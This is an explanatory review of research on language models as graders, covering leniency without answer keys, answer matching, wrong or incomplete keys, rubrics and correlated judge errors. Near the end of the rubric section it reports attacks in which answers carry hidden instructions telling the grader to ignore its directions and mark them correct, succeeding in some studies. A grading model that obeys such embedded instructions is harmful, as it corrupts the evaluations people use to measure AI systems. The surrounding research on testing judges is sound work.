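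They then compared 37 models on nine benchmarks, with models judging their own answers, those of other models in the same family, such as a larger version, or those of models from other families. The gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families.

When models judged their own answers or those of models in the same family, better solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong ones. When they judged answers from other families, this share fell slightly as models got better at solving. Lu and colleagues also found that a judge accepted more of a generator's wrong answers when the generator's written solutions were more similar to its own. A judge that re-solves the problem would behave this way, because it would confirm mistakes that it also makes.

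Krumdick and colleagues found a similar bias. On average, their judges passed a wrong answer more often when they had written it themselves. The gap was especially large when a judge had no answer key or used its own answer as the key, and it narrowed when the judge had a human key.

Another reason self-checking adds little for recent models may be that they already check their work while solving, so they have less to gain from another check. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

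Gains also varied by task, and were larger for mathematics, sudoku and 3-SAT than for tests of factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Gains were also small for matrix multiplication. Freivalds' algorithm is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, although Lu and colleagues write that none exists. A judge that doesn't use it has to multiply the matrices again.

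### Checking less accurately than solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) found that models were often worse at checking solutions to a task than at solving it themselves. This was true of multiple-choice questions, programming and problems with several steps. Models were more reliable at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were otherwise right. However, Hard2Verify, a benchmark for checking written mathematics step by step, found that models were better at checking than at solving.

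This is a stranger result than it may seem. On a question with a single right answer, a judge could ignore the submitted reasoning, solve the problem and compare. Whenever its own answer was right, its verdict would be right as well, so it would grade at least as accurately as it solves. A judge that does worse than this would have done better not to look at the submission until it had an answer of its own. (On multiple-choice questions, part of the gap could come from the format, if the solver can compare all the options while the judge has to pass or fail one.)

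The own-key condition in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing that remedy, because the judge had its own answer beside the one it was grading. In one version, the judges had to pick the correct one of two answers. Their own keys helped there on questions they had got right, raising Phi-4's kappa from 0.67 to 0.88 and GPT-4o's from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions they had got wrong, Phi-4's kappa stayed at −0.08, slightly worse than chance, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.30 to 0.16. When the judges graded one answer at a time, their own keys made much less difference, even on questions they had got right.

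Solving first can keep a judge model from accepting a wrong answer to a problem it can solve, at least when it compares two answers. It can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and the model can't reliably tell whether it has the knowledge it needs.

### Generous judges in 2026

The models in these experiments date mostly from 2024 and 2025, but more recent work has found the same leniency. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers credit when they had no key. Adding a key reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. In a sample checked against human verdicts, these changes generally brought the judges closer to the humans. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with keys before relying on it without them.

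In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small models as judges, roughly 60–65% of the errors made by the best three were wrong answers accepted as correct. That figure depends on how many of the answers were wrong, so it is weaker evidence than a true negative rate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting balanced accuracy. On 500 test pairs, a judge scored 0.645 without help and 0.919 with a reference answer.

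*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on calculations about perovskites, a class of materials for solar cells. Six models wrote 4,530 answers to 755 questions, and only 20.4% were correct. Without an answer key, judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not reliably tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. Because so few answers were correct, even a much better judge would accept many wrong ones. If it accepted 90% of the correct answers and rejected 68% of the wrong ones, only about 42% of the answers it accepted would be correct.

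The perovskite and *SLMJury* results are for small judges. The best models of late 2026 can solve far more problems, so they should be better at grading the same answers. But they will often have to grade answers from generators as strong as themselves, and the judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were worst at catching errors in such answers.

Adding more unaided judges is another possible remedy. Jain and colleagues tried it on feedback for student programs, where most judges had caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. Majority voting helped only marginally, according to *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore. The researchers instead proposed a minority veto, in which a few objections are enough to reject an answer.

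A calculation shows why a veto might work better than a majority vote. Suppose five judges each object to 25% of wrong answers and 4% of correct ones, independently of each other. A majority vote, which needs three objections, would reject only about 10% of the wrong answers, fewer than a single judge does. A veto, which needs only one, would reject 76% of the wrong answers but also 18% of the correct ones. Real judges miss some of the same errors, so the true improvement would be smaller.

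### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Facts are the clearest case in which unaided models can grade answers they could not have given. Someone who can't remember the name of a river may still recognise it when they hear it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied when language models can also recognise facts they can't recall. They distinguish this gap from the computational gap in problems such as sudoku, and from an aesthetic gap, where a model can prefer better writing than it can produce.

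Nobody outside the developers knows how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten sentences expressing each. They trained eight open models on these sentences alone. As training went on, they tested whether each model could state the fact, confirm the true version and reject a false one.

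The models learned to check invented facts before they could state them. For a while, a model could judge answers well above chance but produce almost none of them itself. The gap usually closed with enough training, but in one small model it never did. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly.

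In another experiment, the researchers changed the answers in the training sentences. When asked a question, the models soon gave only the new answer, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The new sentences did not include a statement that the old answer was wrong. Accepting outdated answers is a serious weakness in a judge because they are a common kind of wrong answer.

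GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same stages with real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked them about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor check the most obscure facts. They could check more of the better-covered facts than they could state, and they could do both with the best-covered ones. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but when checking scores it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones.

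Suppose two people disagree about the score of one of those games and one of them is right. If GPT 5.4 checks both scores and its verdicts are independent, it will accept only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. The rest of the time it will accept both or neither, which doesn't settle the disagreement.

This contradicts the hypothesis that "to grade, one must first be able to answer", at least for facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but not to recall. It also seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that checking adds little on tests of factual knowledge. That may be because those tests are multiple-choice. A solver that sees the right answer among the options only has to recognise it, so a judge has no advantage.

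How well a model recognises facts also depends on the wrong answers used to test it. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a particular place in the American music charts in a given week. Models were less likely to reject a false claim when the song had held that place the week before or after than when it was another song from the top ten. A real generator's mistakes may well be the more plausible kind, so tests with randomly altered facts can make a judge look better than it would be in use.

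More reasoning time made no meaningful difference to how well the models recalled facts or, overall, to how well they checked them. A model can work out the cost of Abigail's lease, but not a basketball score. More reasoning time did make OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. Nano, the smallest model in the GPT 5.4 family, declined to answer most questions about the less well-covered facts, but still gave a verdict when the researchers showed it an answer to check.

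## Answer keys

If the answer key gives $4,875 for a question about Abigail's lease, a judge only has to decide whether the generator's answer means the same thing, which requires no knowledge of accounting. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tells its judge models that they do not need to answer the question themselves.

The judge first finds the final answer in a response that may be several paragraphs long. It then compares that answer with the key and ignores differences that don't change the meaning. "4,875 dollars" and "a liability of $4,875.00" both match, but "$48.75" does not. The instructions in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also tell the judge to allow extra details that don't contradict the answer, and to reject a response that gives several possible answers without choosing one. Otherwise a generator could pass by listing every plausible figure.

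### Matching by program and by model

A program can compare an answer with the key when answers have a standard form, such as a number. These programs seldom accept wrong answers, but they can reject many correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic checkers, reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers they accept are correct, but that on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

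The rejected answers often differ from the key only in form. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) describes a problem about the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight *P*. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer was $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the key's was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by $\sqrt{6}$ gives the second, but the benchmark's program compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit.

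Such errors can also look like a finding. In one experiment in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a program rejected 646 of 800 correct responses because they included a source marker that the prompt had asked for. The marker was more common in responses to prompts with a misleading hint, so the hint appeared to cut accuracy by 38.5 percentage points. Looser rules can accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the number in the key is 10,000 or more.

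A language model can match an answer to the key even when the two differ in form in a way that no rule covers. Chandak and colleagues tested this on the MATH competition problems by measuring how well models' marks agreed with a program's. With a key, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek V3, almost 400 times as large, scored 0.72 without a key and 0.98 with one.

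Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than matching it to an answer key. If a question asks for a network that contains a loop, infinitely many networks are correct, and most look nothing like the one in the key. Looking for a loop is easier and more accurate than comparing the answer with the key.

### Answer matching instead of multiple choice

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple choice in benchmarks with answer matching. The model being tested answers the question without seeing any options, and a judge compares its answer with the key. This removes the shortcuts that let a model pick the right option without being able to produce it.

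The researchers also tried showing the generator one option at a time and asking whether it was correct. On the MATH problems, this gave a score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But its agreement with the program on individual questions was only 0.43, higher than the 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice but far below answer matching. So a method can get a model's average score about right while misgrading many of its answers.

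Few people can mark questions from every academic field unaided, so for two harder benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, human graders compared free answers from four leading models with the answer keys. The researchers kept the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders considered specific enough to have a single answer. Recent models given the key agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple choice and models grading without a key did much worse. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded without a key, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

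Because the human graders used the same keys, this shows that models can apply a key much as people do. It doesn't show that the keys were correct. If a key was wrong, the people and the models would probably have made the same mistake.

With answer matching, scores on the GPQA-Diamond questions that the researchers kept fell by more than 20% across models, and some models changed places in the ranking. Multiple choice also overstated accuracy in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), where chatbots answered 850 questions about the news in both formats, but the comparisons between chatbots remained valid.

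Answer matching can cost less than multiple choice, despite the extra judge. Chandak and colleagues found that models write longer responses when given options, because they often solve the problem without the options first, then go through them if their answer isn't listed.

The method needs questions with one correct answer, however it is worded. Many multiple-choice questions only make sense with their options, and removing those questions cut the two benchmarks by more than half. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a generator could fool the judge, for example with a deliberately vague answer.

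### Taking the key away

An exam's marking standard may include an official answer and criteria with points for each level of performance. Lin used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations to test how much each part helps a judge. The questions required short answers, essays and drawings described in words, in subjects from physics to Chinese.

The six judges were two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six also wrote the answers. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each judge marked all eight sheets three times, giving 3,456 verdicts in total. The blank sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

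Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The judge term is the variance in how generous the judges are overall. The residual covers everything else, such as a judge being unusually harsh on one answer. At an ICC of 1, the judges all give an answer the same mark.

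Suppose one judge gives three answers 2, 4 and 6 points, and another gives them 3, 5 and 7. The variance between answers is 4, the variance between judges is 0.5 and the residual is 0, so the ICC is 4/4.5, or 0.89. Now suppose one judge gives the answers 4, 4.5 and 5 points, and the other gives them 5, 5.5 and 6. The judges still differ by one point on every answer, but the ICC is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. A low ICC can therefore mean that judges disagree, or that they give all the answers similar scores.

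With the full marking standard, the ICC for the six judges was 0.922. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Luna's own answers from 79% to 93% of full marks, but it changed the average marks either model gave as a judge by less than one percentage point. Lin also had two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, mark every sheet, and their marks differed from the cheap judges' consensus by no more than the cheap judges' own marks did.

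For twelve of the questions, Lin then removed parts of the standard and had the six judges mark the same answers again. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed the ICC, which went from 0.880 to 0.888. When Lin removed the official answer too, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks. More reasoning now helped GPT-5.6 Luna, whose marks were on average 0.143 of full marks away from the original consensus at low effort and 0.114 away at high effort.

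The effect of removing the key depended on whether the judges could work out the answer themselves. On a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve, the gaps in marks between better and worse answers were as wide as before. On questions they could only check against the key, the gaps shrank to about a third of their original size. This supports the earlier evidence that judges without a key grade by solving the problem.

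The pattern comes from few questions, because only five of the twelve had clear differences between answers. Three of the twelve were essays with no official answer, so the experiment can't show what a key would do for them. The judges also gave the six writers' essays nearly equal marks under every condition, and without human marks nobody can tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges missed the differences.

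No human graded any of the answers, so the ICC measures whether the judges agreed, not whether they were right. The sheet of official answers is a limited check, because it would match the key even if the key were wrong. The six judges were only two models, both capable, so the experiment doesn't show how well a weaker model would judge.

### When the judge and the key disagree

The answer in a judge's key may differ from the one the judge would give itself. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts using four sets of short factual questions. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon in the key with Jens Lehmann, or with a randomly chosen person who had never played football. They wrote one answer to match the original key and one to match the altered key, then had 13 judges grade both answers against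 both keys. A judge that followed the key would accept the two matching pairs and reject the other two, so guessing would score 50%.

The falls in accuracy were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the researchers replaced the keys at random.

| Judge | Accuracy with original keys | Accuracy with swapped keys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
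| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning mode | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges' accuracy fell most when they used the swapped key to grade the answer written to match it, which they often rejected. The problem almost disappeared when the swapped key was an answer the judge itself had given, so poor instruction-following alone doesn't explain it. The problem was worse when the new name was famous, and milder for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs.

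Changing the instructions did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. Telling it more firmly to follow the key reduced its drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not safer. However, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four sets, so the weakness may mostly affect older models.

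When the key is wrong, though, a judge that overrides it gives the right verdict. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when judges follow false keys. Three people had marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked the same answers with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a solution the researchers had corrupted, for instance by flipping a sign or making a value ten times too large.

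The researchers measured error as the average difference from the human mark, as a share of the marks available. Averaging the five models' marks gave an error of 0.127 with no solution, 0.083 with the correct solution and 0.316 with the false one. Every model did worse with a false solution than with none. Individual human markers differed from the majority mark by 0.051.

Even with false keys, the models ranked the answers in roughly the same order as humans did. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, fell from 0.885 with correct keys to 0.772 with false ones. The models probably gave many correct answers some credit, because judges that followed the false keys completely would have rejected the correct answers and most of the wrong ones, leaving little to rank.

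These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a set of keys needs to be. If a share *q* of the keys is false, the average error is 0.083(1 − *q*) + 0.316*q*, which equals the error without keys (0.127) when *q* is about 0.19. So the five models would mark more accurately with the keys than without them if fewer than about one key in five were false. Real mistakes in keys may be subtler than the ones tested, and stronger models that make fewer errors unaided would need better keys.

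Some benchmarks may not meet this standard. Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to review answers that were marked wrong, or possibly marked wrong, on six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, they traced 194 to the question or the key, 95 to the grader, and only 19 to the model. In the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, at least 86 of 202 questions were faulty, although some of these were ambiguous and did not have a wrong key. After the researchers removed the faulty questions and corrected the grading, the model's score on that part rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

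Wrong answer keys do the most harm when the generator is very good. A weak generator would get many of the affected questions wrong anyway, but one that solves every problem correctly still loses marks wherever the key is wrong. For most of the benchmarks, the physicists saved time by reviewing only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. This finds many bad keys but misses any where the model made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

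### Correct answers that the key leaves out

An answer key can be true and still omit other correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared keys with human judgments on short factual questions. On 141 answers, a program that accepted only the key's exact wording rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Some of the correct answers were paraphrases, and others were facts the key did not list. A looser program, which accepted any answer containing the key's wording, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

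A language model can recognise a paraphrase, but if it relies on the key it will still reject a correct answer that the key omits. Feng and colleagues tested this on 26 answers that had been marked wrong using a benchmark's keys but that people had found correct. Model judges given only the keys scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while those also given relevant facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78.

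In a larger sample, the researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers the benchmark marked wrong were correct, while only about 4% of those it marked correct were wrong. So the benchmark's grade is much more reliable when an answer matches the key than when it doesn't.

The problem is worse on some benchmarks than others. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about images, a judge model accepted 28% to 48% of the answers marked wrong on one benchmark, but at most 4% on a benchmark about charts.

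Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm, which accepts an answer that matches the key and otherwise searches Wikipedia for independent evidence. The search uses only the question, so the answer can't influence which facts it finds. On new answers, FactForm's scores for correct answers fell short of full marks by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.20 for the best judge that had only the key. But it gave wrong answers slightly more credit, 0.07 compared with 0.03, and cost about four times as much.

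This help is useful only when the key is incomplete. On answers that the benchmark's keys had marked correct, the judge with only the key was more accurate than FactForm. If a question has a few correct answers, listing them all may be simpler, but nobody can list every good essay or summary. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference answer helps when it is the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many.

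## Rubrics for work with no single right answer

When a task has many good answers, such as giving advice or planning research, a grader can use a rubric instead of an answer key. A rubric is a list of criteria, and the expert who writes it assigns points to each one. Some criteria describe mistakes and carry negative points. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets and adds up their points to get the score.

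Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make garlic oil at home. Garlic in oil can grow the bacteria that cause botulism, a dangerous form of food poisoning, so the oil has to go in the fridge and keeps for only a few days. The table shows two answers graded with a five-item rubric. One is short and safe. The other is detailed and mentions botulism, but says that boiling the jar removes the risk and that the oil will then keep in a cupboard for three months.

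| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives steps that work | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Says that garlic in oil can cause botulism | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives quantities of garlic and oil | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Says to keep the oil in the fridge and use it within days | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Says that the oil is safe in a cupboard | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 5 | 7 |

Dividing each total by 10, the sum of the positive points, gives the safe answer 50% and the dangerous one 70%. With a pass mark of 70%, only the dangerous answer passes, even though every verdict in the table is correct.

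This result comes from the weights. A penalty of 10 would lower the detailed answer's score to −1. But a penalty only works for mistakes that the rubric's author thought of. This rubric has no penalty, for example, for telling people to check old garlic oil by tasting it.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a similar case from a Polish legal exam. A judge model that had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three, because each contained an error serious enough to fail it whatever its other merits. Nagl recommends that examiners define such errors in advance and penalize them with minus points or a lower grade, but no experiment has shown whether this would have caught the errors in the Polish case.

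### How researchers build rubric benchmarks

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to grade answers to research problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Forty-five scientists wrote problems that should take a researcher at least three to five hours, each with a ten-point rubric. At least two other experts reviewed every problem, and if the writer and reviewers could not agree, they discarded it. The public set contains 60 of these problems.

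Answers earn points for steps as well as conclusions. In a problem about waves in a plasma, one point is for restricting the analysis to the first two harmonics and another is for the correct general formula. An answer succeeds if it earns at least seven points. GPT-5.2, one of the two best models in the original tests, succeeded 25% of the time.

A pass mark like this discards information. A model that earns six points on every problem gets 0%, while one that earns seven points on half the problems and none on the rest gets 50%, despite averaging only 3.5 points. One wrongly refused point can also turn a success into a failure.

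*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) needed much longer rubrics. AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without seeing the rubrics, which together contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. The researchers wrote each rubric with an author of the paper being reproduced. They split the paper's main results into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes.

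These criteria form a tree, in which the score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. A criterion's share of the total is the product of the weights along its path. If a paper has five equally weighted results and one of them has four equally weighted criteria, each of those criteria is worth 1/5 × 1/4, or 5% of the total. If another result has 100 equally weighted criteria, each is worth 0.2%. A result therefore doesn't count for more just because it is split into more criteria.

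A program runs the agent's code on a fresh machine before grading. Some criteria require only code that looks correct, while others require evidence that it ran or that its results match the paper's. An agent can therefore earn points for good code that never produced the right result.

### Checking the judges against experts

Starace and colleagues found that an expert could take tens of hours to grade one attempt, so they built a judge that grades one criterion at a time. They tested it on five partial replications that people had already graded. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Random verdicts would score 0.49. With the model o3-mini, the judge scored 0.83 and cost $66 per paper. With the larger model o1, it scored 0.84 and cost $830. They call the judge a reasonable stand-in for a person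 but less accurate than an expert.

Splitting a hard judgement into many small ones reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a consistent tendency to score too high or too low. Suppose a rubric has 416 criteria, the PaperBench average, all weighted equally, and a judge is right about 83% of the met criteria and 83% of the unmet ones. If its mistakes are independent, chance will typically move the total by only about two percentage points. But for an attempt that truly meets 21% of the criteria, the judge would report about 31% on average, because most criteria are unmet and it wrongly passes 17% of those.

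HealthBench uses rubrics to grade chatbot replies about health. Nagl reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other on the 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were important across many cases. That is a modest standard when physicians often disagree. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) later tested three inexpensive models on a sample of HealthBench verdicts, and the models matched the majority of human raters 70% to 80% of the time.

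Newer medical benchmarks report similar checks. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, three judges from different companies each agreed with physicians at 0.81 to 0.83 on a scale that corrects for chance. For GPT-5, agreement was 0.92 on criteria that describe mistakes and 0.77 on those that describe good features, probably because physicians awarded points for good features more readily. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Changing the grader altered its scores more than its rankings, and two graders agreed on four of the top five models.

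Judges seem to do better with specific criteria than with general ones. In *RubricsTree* (2026), which covers AI health assistants, agreement with experts rose from a kappa of 0.43 when grading by general principles to 0.79 with detailed rubrics. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found that criteria written for a particular case gave more consistent results than several broad ratings, such as how clearly the system explained things.

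Simple verdicts are also easier to agree on. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had the model Qwen 2.5 72B grade short science answers using a reference answer and a rubric. It matched the human grade 76% of the time when there were two possible grades and 57% when there were five. Guessing is easier with two grades, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Nagl warns that coarse grades raise agreement partly by throwing away information. Two graders may both mark an answer "correct" when one thinks it excellent and the other barely acceptable.

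Most of these checks used ordinary answers, and a judge can do worse on answers written to fool it. Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with text such as an instruction to ignore the directions and mark the answer correct, and their judge rejected more than 90% of these replacements. But Nagl cites a study in which instructions hidden inside answers worked in 57% of attacks, averaged over several rubric-based graders.

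### Partial credit for wrong conclusions

*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) graded the same work with both an answer key and a rubric. AI agents analysed raw data about which genes are active in different parts of a tissue. In one task, they had to work out what distinguishes the regions of a lung tumour most closely related to the cancer's spread elsewhere. The agents chose their conclusions from a fixed vocabulary, so a program could check them against the key. Four judge models also scored each run against a rubric of important decisions, such as choosing the right comparison or avoiding a known trap.

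Only 47 of 792 runs (5.9%) passed the exact grader, but of the 770 runs with valid scores from all four judges, 725 (94%) earned some rubric credit. Earning some credit is easy, so the average scores are more informative. Runs that passed the exact grader averaged 72% on the rubric, and runs that failed averaged 46%. Even among the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores, only 34% had reached the right conclusion.

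Rubric scores had a correlation of 0.24 with whether a single run passed, and 0.361 with the pass rate over repeated runs by the same model on the same task. Both correlations are low partly because so few runs passed. If half had passed, with the same gap in average scores between passing and failing runs and the same spread within each group, the 0.24 would have been about 0.46. Even then, rubric scores would be a poor substitute for checking the conclusion.

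The rubric also ranked models differently than the number of correct conclusions did. Gemini 3.5 Flash was among the three systems with the most correct conclusions, 8 out of 72, but averaged 46.5% on the rubric. GPT-5.4 averaged about 63% on the rubric but had only 4 correct conclusions when run with the same software. The four judges' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.93, so disagreement among the judges can't explain the difference in rankings.

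Diks and colleagues read 75 of the runs themselves. Some that scored well on the rubric had done most of the analysis correctly and then chosen the wrong final answer, or had left out part of it. The researchers therefore use the rubric to find out where an agent went wrong, and the exact grader to decide whether it succeeded. But the exact grader rejects valid conclusions that its authors didn't anticipate. Some of the well-scored failures may be valid conclusions rejected in this way, and Diks and colleagues say it would take an expert review to find out.

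### Judges that repeat each other's mistakes

A panel of judges can correct a mistake only if some of its members get that item right. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested how often this happens, using about 5,000 rubric verdicts from seven benchmarks that also had human verdicts. They compared three language models from different companies with Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning. Jev works so differently from the language models that it might have made its errors on different items.

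On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, all on criteria with several levels, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. They gave that verdict only about 50% of the time on other items with the same criterion and the same human verdict. For a second decision model, from another company, 87% of the language models' verdicts repeated its errors, compared with an expected rate of about 48%. Using more expensive language models made little difference to the result for Jev.

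No panel reliably beat the most accurate single judge. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems explain hospital discharge instructions, also found no benefit from adding two judges. All three judges' ratings of conversation quality correlated with physicians' at only 0.28 to 0.29. However, nearly all the conversations received high ratings from everyone, which left few differences to rank.

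Some of the shared errors may have been the human raters' mistakes. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The human raters also followed each benchmark's original instructions, while on criteria with several levels the judges read versions that Rao and Callison-Burch had written. The judges may all have missed the same unwritten conventions. In either case, agreement among judges is weak evidence that a verdict is right, so a benchmark's authors still need people to check a sample.

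### Who writes the rubric

Good rubrics take a lot of expert time. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write them well. Nagl mentions a set of Chinese legal tasks that took experts about three hours each, including the rubric. Having a language model write the criteria would take much less expert time.

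A judge's results can depend heavily on the grading material it is given. In one study of German law exams, GPT-5 agreed with human markers better when it had the grading scheme than when it had the sample solution, and best when it had both. The same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less. In Lin's experiment on Taiwanese exams, however, the official answer mattered more than the criteria. Nagl still concludes that a rubric written for the task does more than anything else to bring a judge's marks close to people's.

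In the direct comparisons that Nagl found, model-written rubrics were worse than expert ones. The models had no reference solution, which may have put them at a disadvantage. For a benchmark based on the Korean bar exam, a model wrote the rubrics from expert solutions, and lawyers reviewed 27% of them. The judge's scores correlated with lawyers' scores at 0.8, or 0.7 on hard questions, while lawyers' scores correlated with each other at 0.93 on easy questions. These figures don't show whether the rubrics or the judge caused the gap. In essay scoring, rubrics that researchers refined using human-scored essays did as well as detailed human-written ones.

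A reference solution doesn't show how many points each step deserves, which other solutions are just as good, or which mistakes are worst. A model that writes a rubric has to decide these things itself, which takes knowledge of the subject. For example, a model that incorrectly classified garlic oil as safe to keep in a cupboard could write a rubric that gave points for that claim. As with a faulty answer key, the mistake would affect every answer graded with it.

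Nagl therefore recommends that a model only draft the rubric, marking which criteria come from the solution and which are its own assumptions. An expert should then review and adopt the result. Nobody yet knows whether the resulting rubrics can match an expert's own at an acceptable cost.

### Answers the author did not foresee

A rubric describes the solutions its author thought of, so a good answer of another kind may meet few of its criteria. Under German examination law, examiners may not mark a legal solution as wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if they expected a different one.

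This rule is hard to apply to points. In an example of Nagl's, question A is worth four points and question B six, but B only arises if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who makes a good case for "no" never reaches B. A perfect answer to A would then score only 40% if graded out of ten points, but 100% if graded out of four, for less work than candidates who had to answer both questions. Nagl leaves it to the examiner to decide how scores for the two routes should compare.

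If "no" is wrong, the candidate should lose points for that mistake, but not again for later steps that follow logically from it. The judge must therefore check the later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision, not the model solution.

A rubric can allow for some unexpected answers by giving points for the argument instead of the conclusion. Nagl suggests sending any other unforeseen solution to the examiner. This works only if the judge recognises that an unfamiliar answer might be right, and Nagl found no study that had tested legal graders on alternative solutions. The closest evidence comes from Thai bar-exam essays that three examiners had graded differently because the rules were unclear. Of 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none matched the defensible minority view.

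Stronger generators are likely to make this problem worse. Diks and colleagues expect better models to solve their biology tasks by valid routes that the current graders don't allow for. A judge has no criteria for such a route, so it must either assess the argument on its merits, as in blind grading, or mark down a correct answer.

### Work that resists criteria

Some qualities, such as persuasiveness and good judgement, are hard to break into separate items. Nagl describes an experiment in which practising lawyers graded answers to legal tasks at three levels of quality. Their rankings correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at only 0.15 when they used rubrics. GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs (0.38) than with rubrics (0.20).

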